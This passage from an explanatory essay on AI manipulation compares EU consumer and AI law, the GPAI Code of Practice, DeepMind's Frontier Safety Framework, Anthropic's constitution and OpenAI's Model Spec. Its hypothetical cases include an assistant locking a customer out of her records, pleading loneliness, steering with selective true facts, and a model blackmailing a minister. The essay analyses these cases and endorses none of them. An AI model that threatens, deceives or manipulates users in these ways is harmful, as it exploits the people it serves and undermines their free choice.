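Even setting aside the harm threshold, the laws treat the lockout differently. Under the directive, an authority judging whether a practice is aggressive must consider disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract and threats to do something illegal. A lockout could be both. The directive can also apply even if Maya has an acceptable alternative. If she had copies of her records, a philosopher would call the lockout pressure rather than coercion, but it might still significantly impair an average customer's freedom of choice.

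Neither law gives a clear answer about the plea. The blacklist covers a trader's claim that his job is at risk, but not an assistant's claim to be lonely. Both laws use an average person as their benchmark, and the plea may not sway an average customer. The guidelines allow authorities to consider individuals if manipulation is closely tailored, which would help a case against an assistant that pleaded only with customers it had found to be easily moved.

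### Manipulation as a danger on a large scale

Two other texts treat manipulation as something a very capable model might do to a whole society. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, names four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

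The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as means of manipulation, whereas Article 5 doesn't restrict lawful persuasion. The code gives particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect, but influence doesn't have to be hidden to count. It doesn't name threats, although a model that blackmailed a minister would be influencing someone who makes high-stakes decisions.

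In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the levels of ability at which a model would need extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Because the level is defined by effect, a model could reach it by changing millions of minds with selected true facts, but not by filling every message with guilt and false urgency that changed nobody's mind.

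The framework is meant to catch dangerous abilities, so it makes sense to look for an effect. Counting cues would be a poor way to detect danger, since extra cues made no significant difference to the outcomes in Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies. But the framework doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a companion app is treating her badly.

In April 2025, OpenAI instead dropped persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its own framework. It said it would handle the problem through rules about how people use its products and how its models behave.

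### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic describes Claude's intended character and behaviour in a document it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. This rules out white lies, and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. Maya's list of facts about tax fines would therefore break the same rule as the false warning. The rule applies only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so Claude can still write a one-sided essay on request.

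The constitution treats manipulation separately and identifies it mainly by the methods used. Claude should not influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency, and should appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rule is close to the trickery account of manipulation, under which fear of lung disease is relevant to smoking but guilt is not relevant to budgeting software. The rule would also permit the photographs that Daniel's coach shows him.

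Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test works well for the assistant with a hidden sponsor, but less well for a teenager who openly nags for a phone, or for a bank's chatbot that discloses the bank's interest and still steers customers to the worse fund, as in Greubel and colleagues' experiment.

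Claude's constitution lists threats as an example of manipulation, alongside false urgency and exploiting emotions. Most philosophers would object to that classification, but it closes the gap left by Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not direct it to manipulate users against those users' interests. Of the five replies to Maya, only the fair comparison would clearly be acceptable.

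OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company's announcement of the latest revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves."

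In the October 2025 version of the principles it calls red lines, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the revision left the red lines unchanged. They don't define manipulation, and they are about what people use the models for. The value of human agency comes nearer to covering what a model does to the person it is talking to. Its test is whether people end up better able to choose.

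Under the new version, the model should also consider what a person would want on reflection. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should think about how a user, such as someone about to send an angry email, might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. It may raise those points, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI wrote this as guidance on following people's intentions, but it also suggests a good test for manipulation. If Maya would change her mind after hearing about the download, an assistant that supports her agency should mention it.

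Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's model shouldn't shape its answers to please people, and should treat questions objectively unless someone asks it to argue for one side. Newsroom America adds that both developers and users can ask for a particular perspective. A campaign could therefore run a one-sided chatbot, which raises the transparency question of whether voters must be told that it is one-sided.

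None of the five values mentions threats, whereas the constitution gives them as an example. A lockout would presumably conflict with harm minimisation and human agency, but the model would have to infer this.

The two companies also differ in who can change the rules. The Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override those at the top, but app developers and users can explicitly override many of the defaults lower down. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule, which developers can override. Mowshowitz says the order of authority has not fundamentally changed since. A game company can therefore have a character lie to players. The budgeting company could try the same with Maya, but doing so to customers at scale would cross the red line on manipulation, and OpenAI's top-level rules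 against breaking the law would also apply.

Company rules describe what developers are aiming for. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. If a model breaks its developer's rules, Maya can't take those rules to a regulator as she could with the directive.

### A right not to be manipulated

In the 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein proposes a right not to be manipulated. He defines manipulation by the means used, as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. A moral right of this kind would apply against governments as well as companies.

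Sunstein is more cautious about turning a right not to be manipulated into law. An earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft*, warned that a general right could be too vague for people to know what it forbids, and so broad that it covered much of ordinary life. Most lies and unkind acts are legal. Sunstein proposes starting with the worst practices, those that trick people out of money or time without their real consent. The law already punishes people who take money by force or by lying, and on this argument it should also punish those who take it by manipulation. An early target would be a subscription that renews because the company buried the terms.

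Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined at all. A critic of the proposal could add that a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover is entitled to know in advance what it may not do. Akbulut and colleagues' raters couldn't agree on the hard cases, and if regulators did no better, the outcome of a case would depend on who heard it.

Defenders can reply that courts already work with many inexact terms, such as "reasonable", "unfair" and "undue influence", and that the same study's automated judge had little difficulty with clear examples. A law can start with clear cases and develop through decisions about harder ones. EU consumer law already does this by combining broad bans with a list of specific practices that are always unfair.
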